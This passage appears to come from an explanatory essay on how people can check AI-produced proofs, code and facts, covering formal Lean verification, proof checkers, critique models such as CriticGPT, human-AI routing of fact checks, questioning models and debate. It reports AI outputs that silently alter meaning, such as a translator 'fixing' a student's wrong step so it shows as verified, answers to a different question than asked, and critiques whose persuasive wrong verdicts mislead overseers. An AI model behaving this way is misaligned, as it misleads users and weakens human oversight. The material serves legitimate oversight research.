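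| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, vote of 16 | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| gpt-5-mini, single judge | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| gpt-5-mini, vote of 16 | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
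| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A zero means that the single judge flagged so many correct proofs that it could meet the limit only by passing everything. With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify let through 46% fewer wrong proofs than the vote, averaged over the three sets. It also beat the vote on FirstProof-Eval when both used the same amount of computation, so the gain doesn't come simply from running the model more.

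The exact figures are less certain than the ranking. For OSVerify and the vote, Nie and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test proofs, and a threshold chosen in advance would probably do worse. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 right proofs, so "no more than 5%" means that a method could wrongly flag one but not two. On Putnam100, the right proofs are official solutions and the wrong ones come from AI models, so a checker might be separating them partly by style.

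The models in the table are also weak by the standards of late 2026. Nie and colleagues picked them to imitate a situation in which the problems are too hard for the checker to solve.

Suppose only 10 of 100 proofs are right. With the FirstProof-Eval rates for gpt-oss-120b and a 5% false-alarm rate, the vote and OSVerify would each pass 9.5 right proofs, but the vote would also pass about 58 wrong ones and OSVerify about 38. An expert would then read about five proofs for each right one with OSVerify, compared with seven with the vote and ten with no filter. The chance that a passed proof is right would be 14% with the vote and 20% with OSVerify, which is still far too low for an outsider to rely on.

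### Twelve clean reviews

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models on real research papers. One gave an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify found a mistake in an early draft that human readers and twelve rounds of review by Claude and GPT-6 models had missed. Liu adds in his November notes that OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than some of the reviewing models, and that it suggested fixes for the three places the mistake affected.

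Liu co-authored both the OSVerify paper and the Manin proof, so the two accounts aren't independent. The case also became known because OSVerify succeeded. A fair comparison would include mistakes that OSVerify missed and another reviewer caught, as well as its false alarms on research papers.

Still, one such case shows that twelve clean reviews in a row can miss the same mistake. If each review had even a one in three chance of catching it, independent of the others, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been under 1%. Liu describes something similar with another AI-assisted proof. OSVerify found a major error in the first draft, GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof again.

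The system also reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints and found a mistake in every one, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after the mistakes were corrected. A checker can therefore be right about a mistake even when the main result is correct, and someone who can't follow the proof would have trouble telling whether the mistake undermines the result.

### Proofs that need no trust in the model

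In Lean, the author, human or AI, writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and a short list of axioms. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects it, however convincing it looks in English. A proof that passes is as good as anyone else's, regardless of how often the model makes errors.

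The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

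They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier for AI-made Lean proofs. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers:

- **Is the statement right?** The Riemann hypothesis was already written out in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people built the whole library on their own machines and got the same proof file.
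- **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it was exactly the theorem Alpöge's code proved.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last of these guards against a bug in any one checker. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports that he ran all 175,187 modules of the code through the kernel and it rejected none. He also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a gap covered by an extra assumption. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding tool from the same company as the proof, but this matters little because anyone can run the same checks without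 it.

An outsider can rely on this in a way she couldn't rely on Aletheia's verifier. She has to believe that dozens of people, any of whom would have become famous for finding a fault, didn't all make the same mistake, but she doesn't have to understand the proof or believe Anthropic. She still doesn't get an explanation. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out at the time that nobody yet understood why the proof worked.

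### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone who knows the subject still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, this second check was done before the proof existed. KIberblick notes that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded the statement to suit his proof.

Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, and Mathlib had no ready-made statement for all of it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the wording clause by clause. The hypothesis is that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line in the middle of a strip. Some of these functions also have zeros on the edge of the strip, where a number called the real part is 0. The formal statement excludes them by requiring the real part to be greater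 than 0, and it would have been false if it had used "at least 0" instead. A reader needs to know about the zeros on the edge to see why this choice matters.

Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous because they can make a statement too easy to prove. A theorem whose assumptions can never all be true at once is valid but empty, and a kernel will accept a proof of it. The Erdős study shows that such mistakes can be common even without deliberate cheating: of Aletheia's 63 technically correct responses, 50 answered a different question from the one intended. If someone had translated those misreadings into Lean along with their proofs, the kernel would have accepted them. Feng and colleagues therefore say that formal checking can't replace an expert's reading of such problems or establish whether a result is new.

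OpenAI's releases raised the same issue. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the October manuscripts, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about a major result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because its statement was only nine lines long and used Mathlib's own definition. In September, OpenAI released a Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow, and Liu reports a dispute over whether its formal statement captured the original question.

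Software can take over part of this work. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that compares each formal theorem with its source, tests it on numbers, and checks that it isn't empty. An AI agent fixes simple faults, such as a wrong sign or a missing assumption, then reruns the checks and records the correction. Anything the system can't resolve goes on a list for human review. The reviewer reads a few doubtful statements instead of a whole proof, but still needs expertise to judge them.

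### Giving formal checks to students

Almost nobody can read or write Lean, so non-experts need a translator to use it. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built one for students in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. A student writes a proof in ordinary language or uploads a photo of handwritten work. AI models translate each step into Lean and try to prove it, and Lean checks the result. The system then translates the formal version of each step back into English so the student can see how it interpreted the step. It also marks the step green or shows an error message.

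Guo and colleagues analysed two-hour sessions with 23 students, none of whom knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. The students submitted 137 proofs, and people who knew the course marked them. Of these, 56 were correct and complete, 57 contained a mistake, and 24 were correct but unfinished. LeanSide almost never passed a wrong or unfinished proof, but it rejected 15 of the 56 correct and complete proofs (27%), 11 as wrong and four as incomplete.

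OSVerify, by contrast, rarely flags a correct proof but passes many wrong ones, which suits an expert who will read the proofs that pass. A student who will stop working once her proof passes needs a checker that seldom misses a mistake, even if it sometimes makes her recheck correct work. Nearly every proof that LeanSide passed was correct, and roughly five out of six that it flagged needed more work.

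The translation was the weak point, especially for wrong steps. The AI changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 right steps and 22 of 117 wrong ones. In 12 cases it silently corrected a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't match, because Lean didn't accept the statement until it was fixed. The student then saw a green mark next to a step that was wrong on her page.

Students usually noticed mistranslations when they compared the two versions. They agreed with the expert markers on 83% of the mistranslated steps and 87% of the faithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, a student found her own mistake by noticing that the system had corrected it. Three mistranslations went unnoticed, and each led to wasted work. Students tended to look first at the steps with error messages, so a wrong step marked green got less attention.

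Students also identified LeanSide's false alarms 99% of the time, mostly because the disputed step used something they had just learned in class. One student said a single step was much easier to judge than a whole proof. Another at first dismissed a correct objection to the way he used the norm, or size, of a matrix. He had searched the web, seen an AI-generated summary that began "Yes, you can", and stopped reading. After a second error message, he reread the summary and found that it applied only to particular kinds of norm.

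Overall, 52 rounds of revision moved a proof forward, 25 left the student stuck or misled her, and 11 were spent resubmitting a proof or adding detail to satisfy the system. The error messages were a common obstacle. The expert markers found the explanation of the mistake understandable in only 61 of 97 messages about single steps, because Lean's messages often point to a tiny technical detail where a tutor would point to the main idea. Of the 23 students, 20 said it was good to know the Lean code was there, but that reading it gave them nothing more they needed.

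A message that the whole proof was verified didn't immediately make doubtful students more confident. One who had rated her confidence at 2 out of 5 was only surprised. Her confidence rose after she had gone through the steps and seen that each one matched what she had meant, which Lean can't check.

These students had an advantage over most people who get a proof from an AI. They had written the proofs themselves, so they knew what each step was supposed to say, and they were taking a course on the subject. The researchers had also prepared formal lemmas for each of the 14 questions and tested most of them on old exam answers. The study had no comparison group working with a tutor or an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show whether the students learned more or made fewer mistakes than they would have otherwise. Someone who asks an AI for a proof in an unfamiliar field would see the same green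 marks, but she would have no intended meaning to check the translation against, because she didn't write the proof.

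## Experiments in which people check work with AI critiques

People who check a summary against its source, or a program against its instructions, have something to compare the AI's work with, as did the students who used LeanSide. In principle, they could find a fault on their own. An AI critique may save them time by pointing it out, or waste their time by pointing out a fault that isn't there.

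### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran such an experiment at OpenAI in 2022, with models much weaker than today's. Paid labellers received a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a short summary of one aspect of it. They had to list every fault they could find in the summary, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They worked alone in half of the reviews, and in the rest they also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could copy any of them into the list with one click. Labellers edited only 15% of the critiques they copied.

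The model had written some of the summaries itself, so this part of the experiment tested self-critique. Labellers found fault with 54% of those summaries when they worked alone and 78% when they had the critiques. The average rating they gave the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Labellers may have made more complaints because they accepted false critiques that read well. To check this, the researchers used summaries in which people had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writer of each summary recorded the flaw, then checked whether the labellers had found it and judged whether the labellers' other critiques were valid. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted ones, so the longer lists were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

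The assisted labellers' longer lists still contained more invalid critiques in total. Assisted labellers wrote 0.96 valid critiques per summary and unassisted labellers wrote 0.62, which at those percentages implies about 0.4 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.2 without. Every summary in this check also had a planted flaw, so the result shows how often labellers caught flaws but not how often they reported flaws in sound summaries. The critiques might have led them to mark down sound summaries too.

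The check also covered only summaries that people had written. Nobody had a record of the real flaws in the model's own summaries to compare with the labellers' lists, so the evidence that self-critique helped labellers find real flaws in those summaries is weaker.

### Noticing a flaw and stating it

A critique can help a reader only if the model describes the fault. A model may give an answer a low score without describing what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to score answers and to write critiques, which let them compare the two abilities.

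One experiment compared two ways of choosing between two of the model's summaries for the same question. Choosing by score meant keeping the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. Choosing by critique meant having the model criticise both summaries, asking a person how serious each stated fault was, and keeping the summary with the less serious fault. If choosing by score gives better summaries, the score must contain information that the critiques leave out.

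Choosing by score gave better summaries than choosing by critique, and the advantage was about the same for small and large models. It also worked better on logic puzzles, but choosing by critique worked better on addition and reading comprehension. The researchers suggest that part of the gap on summaries may arise because a score could reflect qualities such as style, even if the model hasn't found any particular fault.

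A weak critique is therefore poor evidence that an answer is sound. If the chatbot gave its ibuprofen reply a low score but could only write "the tone could be warmer", the woman with the sore knee would be better off seeing the score, which might prompt her to call a pharmacist.

### Reviewing code with a critic

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied harder material using CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to comment on ChatGPT's code. The two models had the same starting point but different training, so this was close to self-critique but not quite the same. The reviewers were contractors who also helped to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, during which they could run the code and look things up.

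Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code in ChatGPT's answers and wrote down what they had done, so that the faults were known. They tested each bug on an AI critic and were told to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The researchers think these reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries.

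McAleese and colleagues also trained a model only to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where this model was most confidently wrong, critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. On code, asking a model to state a fault therefore sometimes revealed more than asking it for a score, which is the opposite of the result on summaries.

CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT had written a function that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir-old" would pass too. CriticGPT pointed out this weakness, which a programmer could confirm in a minute. In the same review, it also objected that the function opened files only for reading, which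 is a minor fault at most. Both comments sounded equally confident, so someone who can't program couldn't tell from the wording which one mattered.

The researchers then had contractors start from CriticGPT's comments and delete, edit or add to them. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. On code with naturally occurring bugs, their reviews covered far more of the serious problems than those by unaided contractors, but no more than CriticGPT's. The contractors helped by removing false and trivial complaints, leaving fewer than in CriticGPT's reviews but still more than in reviews by people working alone.

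The team found no more bugs than the critic alone, but it struck a better balance between finding real bugs and inventing false ones. Other contractors, who didn't know where each review came from, preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the unaided human ones 63% of the time and the team's reviews 60% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The contractors on the team contributed by recognising which complaints were false, which a non-expert would struggle to do.

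CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated answers first called "flawless" similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critiques' favor, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

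An experiment in the paper's appendix tested more directly whether critiques lead people to the right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers had to sample many solutions from the model to find pairs this hard to tell apart, and they suspect a single critique of each solution wasn't enough to spot the bugs. They used an early critic, so a stronger one might have helped.

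### Sending uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a division of labour in which people check only the cases where an AI is unsure. They used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the answer key.

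The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind had trained on demonstrations by human fact-checkers. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the checker's confidence, which matched its accuracy fairly well on this task.

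The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers recruited online, who could search the web, were right on 75.1%. Taking the majority vote of the workers who rated each sentence raised their accuracy to 80.6%.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the workers did better, with their majority verdict right on 71.3% and the AI right on 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. The gain is small because those sentences were only 15% of the total, and the workers corrected only about 30 more of the AI's verdicts than they spoiled. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the combination might do slightly worse on new ones.

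### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found hardest. They compared ten groups of about 72 workers each. One group worked without help. Eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, a short form of debate. Every group with help also saw warnings that the AI's output might be misleading.

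The table shows the share of individual ratings that were right in three of these conditions, for the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
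| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but badly misled people when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI and did worse than they would have done alone. Showing the verdict with only a confidence figure also did significant harm. Neither the debate nor search results without selected quotations made a difference.

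The harm from reasoning and verdicts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the overall gain from quotations is less certain. Even if none of the nine kinds of help had worked, the chance of at least one result this strong would have been up to one in five. Quotations alone also didn't do significantly better than quotations with reasoning and verdicts when right and wrong cases were counted together.

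Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations can still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Readers who don't see the AI's verdict have to draw their own conclusion. A program also confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the AI couldn't invent one. The researchers didn't check whether the quotations were sound when the verdict was wrong, so they can't say how often readers overcame misleading evidence.

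*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses "error verifiability" to mean whether a model's justification helps someone judge if its answer is right. It cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, showing everything would beat showing only quotations once the AI was right in more than about 74% of cases. Above about 76%, however, people would do even better by accepting every verdict without checking it. The rates come from the AI's least certain sentences and may differ on easier ones, but they suggest why quotations were most useful after routing had removed the cases in which the AI was usually right.

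Paying people for accuracy didn't solve over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unaided workers' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but the AI's reasoning and verdicts still misled workers who saw them.

### How practice changed the result

Jain and colleagues tested what quotations could add to the whole system by giving them to another 264 workers and collecting more ratings per sentence. The workers' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Together with the AI's verdicts on the rest, these votes gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the workers had no help. Some of the improvement may have come from experience, because people from the earlier rounds could take part.

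A later round with the same pool of workers supports that suspicion. Unaided workers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain ones they scored 74.1%, slightly above the earlier score of less practised workers who saw quotations. Quotations no longer produced a significant gain, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70%. Sending uncertain sentences to people still helped, with the combined system reaching 90.3% with unaided workers and 90.5% with quotations.

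The researchers attribute the rise mainly to practice on these and similar fact-checking tasks, although some weaker workers may also have dropped out. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about her medicine has had no such practice. She is more like the workers in the early rounds, who benefited from quotations, but she doesn't have the majority vote of several people that produced the highest scores.

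### Newer models and other kinds of task

Rishub Jain also led two follow-up studies with newer models and a wider range of questions. The studies tested two common kinds of help, a short list of possible answers with reasons and a breakdown of the task into smaller parts. Neither study showed people a model's criticism of its own answer.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 crowd workers on factual questions, long stories, difficult science and tests of deception. The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the workers' majority vote. Sending uncertain questions to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers in 952 questions. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance,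 so it couldn't be used to identify which cases needed a person.

For some of the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, workers saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's own 37.7%. The explanations mostly helped workers agree with the model when it was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on the questions the model got wrong. The workers did no worse on the model's mistakes than they would have done alone, although Xu and colleagues describe the results as over-reliance.

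*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) did find losses. The study collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether a model was lying or a plan for a robot was unsafe. Some people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons. Others worked through a task that Gemini had broken into parts, most of which it had usually filled in. The table shows how often a vote of three people was right.

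| Questions | Alone | With Claude Sonnet's candidates | With Gemini's breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes but agreed more often when the model was right. That is a worse result for someone whose job is to catch a model's errors. On unsafe robot plans, for instance, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Claude Sonnet's candidates.

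Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by shuffling the candidates and hiding the model's confidence. Even so, when the model's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of lying and 16% on a test of which reply a user had preferred. Since they couldn't see which answer was the model's top one, either the model's reasons for it were persuasive or people tended towards the same mistake.

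The comparison isn't a controlled trial, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and didn't assign people to them at random. They also judged the model right or wrong by its answers in a separate test, which could differ from the advice people saw. On one set of factual questions, the model could search the web in that test but not when it advised people, and accuracy with its candidates fell by 26.3 points. The study didn't test quotations without a verdict, which Shi and colleagues recommend trying next.

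Claude Sonnet and unaided people had similar overall scores but made different mistakes, which is a reason to keep people involved. An oracle that always chose whichever of them was right would have reached 78%. Some of that is luck, because several tests offer only two options. But on the held-out questions, pairing people with either model gave a higher oracle score than pairing the two models with each other. Actual routing gave no benefit on average. Even when the researchers picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each set-up, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

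### The skills these checks required

Saunders and colleagues' labellers mainly had to read carefully. They had the whole passage, and the researchers admit that the task, which took up to about ten minutes, wasn't very hard for people. When labellers read a critique that a summary had left something out, they had a specific point to look for. Jain and colleagues' workers didn't need to know the subject either, but they completed a tutorial and had to pass a short quiz before they started. They then had to decide whether a quotation supported a claim, and they seem to have got better at this with practice.

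CriticGPT's reviewers needed much more to check a critique. They could run a program to test a complaint, and they knew enough Python to delete at least some of the false ones. Contractors with the same background who had to choose between two solutions to a programming competition problem couldn't run the code, and the critiques didn't help them. That test was also harder in other ways, so it doesn't show how much being unable to run the code mattered.

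Breaking a task into parts doesn't remove the need for skill if each part is as specialised as the whole. In Xu and colleagues' study, breaking tasks down lowered people's accuracy by 41.7 points on the graduate-level science questions, although the sample was very small. It also failed on all three deception tests, because the model divided up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and gave people no question about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

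Experts can also have trouble checking an AI's judgements. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. When the researchers planted errors in its output, experts caught 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. The experts were therefore only 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct output (90%) as a wrong one (56%), which makes their approval about as weak a sign of correctness as agreement among a model's repeated answers.

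People who share an AI critique may also judge less independently. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who worked from the same AI critique of a conference paper gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are far too few to show an effect, but if reviewers follow the same critique, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is right.

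Even a quotation from the lithium leaflet might not help the woman with the sore knee. If the quotation is "avoid NSAIDs", she has to know that this group of painkillers includes ibuprofen.

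## Experiments in which non-experts question a model or judge a debate

If the woman with the sore knee has no leaflet, she can still keep questioning the chatbot or have a second model argue against its answer. Researchers have tried both approaches with people who mostly couldn't work out the answer themselves.

Participants' scores should be compared with the model's own accuracy, because people can match it through simple deference, which means asking once and believing the reply. If the model is right 75% of the time, someone who questions it for ten minutes and ends up right 71% of the time may have done much better than guessing, but would have done better to accept the first reply.

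### Questioning a model about exams and stories

Bowman and colleagues let people question an Anthropic assistant however they liked in a chat window. The tasks were the specialised exam questions and the stories with a five-minute limit described earlier, and four people's answers counted for each task. Participants answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed stories |
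|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |

To get the model's best result, the researchers generated 20 chains of reasoning per question and used the one a scoring model preferred. People who talked to the model still scored about ten points higher than they would have by accepting those answers.

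Their notes describe how they did it. On the exam questions, they asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation between questions so that the model couldn't repeat itself. They came to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

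The researchers revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real user. This could have taught people when to trust the model, although their scores rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. People also became overconfident on the exam questions. On the 84 questions where the four people's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, their vote was right 81% of the time. Some had accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to doubt them.

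Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts to see whether questioning the model explained the high scores. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a second set of conversations, which Bowman's team had collected with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

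By a rough calculation, this strategy could produce the whole gain. People would get the 57% they scored alone if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options. If they instead accepted the model's direct answer whenever they didn't know, they would score about 76%, close to the 75% they actually scored with the model. This assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and the ones they don't.

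The message counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because people presumably ask more about hard questions, so long conversations would often end in wrong answers even if the questioning helped. But if the explanation is right, the result depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, and they would have less to add if the model were stronger.

The transcripts showed no such pattern for the stories. Nobody knew the stories in advance, so people had no existing answers to start from. But they had the text and could search it for whatever the model had quoted or mentioned.

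### Questions people couldn't answer alone

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes two experiments designed to rule out prior knowledge. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people speak. The researchers chose the questions so that the model had got exactly three of each person's four right, and told people only that it was right most of the time. People couldn't look anything up, but they received a list of the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

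The model was GPT-3.5. The longer version of the paper names GPT-4 in places, but its appendix and the 2026 version both show that people talked to GPT-3.5.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the model's original answers.

The model had been wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people ended up right on 72 of those. Their overall score implies that they also ended up wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right. So when people departed from the model's original answer, they were right only about four times in ten. With two options per question, they needed to be right more than half the time for these departures to raise their accuracy above the model's.

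Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had avoided the model's mistake. In 20, the model gave them the right answer, although it had given the researchers the wrong one. In 40, the questioning seems to have worked, because people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The other 12 were mostly luck or slips. Skilful questioning therefore seems to have overcome about a fifth of the model's 192 mistakes. Catching contradictions wouldn't help with a mistake that the model makes every time, and the voting tests found many of those.

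Half the people read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the arguments did make people more cautious, as the conversation typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by about three, compared with about five for the others. They were also significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

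People gave less accurate probabilities after reading both arguments. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (lower is better). This is probably because people who hadn't read the arguments trusted the model more, and the model was right on three questions out of four. With a less reliable model, the comparison could go the other way.

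Offering a £6 bonus made no difference. To decide who earned it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each person's way of questioning on new questions, and its accuracy had to rise by ten points. Nobody earned the bonus, but one person's long conversations raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think this approach worked because it gave the model more room to reconsider, much as step-by-step reasoning does. If so, the improvement came from the model giving better answers and had little to do with the person's ability to judge them.

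### Twenty minutes of research with the model's advice

The second experiment comes closer to self-critique because GPT-4 wrote both the answers and advice on how to check them. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions for $17.50 a question. The fields were the same as before, with surgery as the medical field. For each question, participants first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its explanation. They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without using AI.

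Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written about its own answer. One item was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single verb. GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each verb, which anyone with a dictionary can do.

The advice didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and people who saw only the answer were right 74% of the time. In the first wave of 67 participants, people who received the advice did slightly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave of 39, which had looser instructions and a $15 bonus for the most correct answers, the advice made no clear difference.

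Both groups scored just under the 75% they would have got by always accepting GPT-4's answers. In the group without the advice, scores had a standard deviation of only four percentage points, or about two questions out of 48. This suggests that most people went along with GPT-4 on most questions.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although the increase was smaller than for its right ones. One participant who had been misled wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer about surgery may contain many true statements about the condition, and someone who checks a few of them can easily take their accuracy as support for the conclusion.

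The quality of the advice was part of the problem. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 had got wrong. Each set of six included at least one question likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but only 39% of all the questions were likely to do so, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A person who can't answer the original question will probably also struggle to tell which of the six to pursue.

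Ten more people did the same research with no AI help. They were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Seeing an answer first may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones.

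### Why an opponent might help

A model reviewing its own answer can report that it found no errors and stop. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, so one copy has to make the best case it can against the other's answer, even if it would have raised no doubts in a review. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

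In the lithium case, the copy arguing for "ask first" would have a reason to look for drugs that interact badly with ibuprofen, and the woman would then hear about the kidneys' role in the interaction. As with self-critique, this works only if the model has learned about that interaction.

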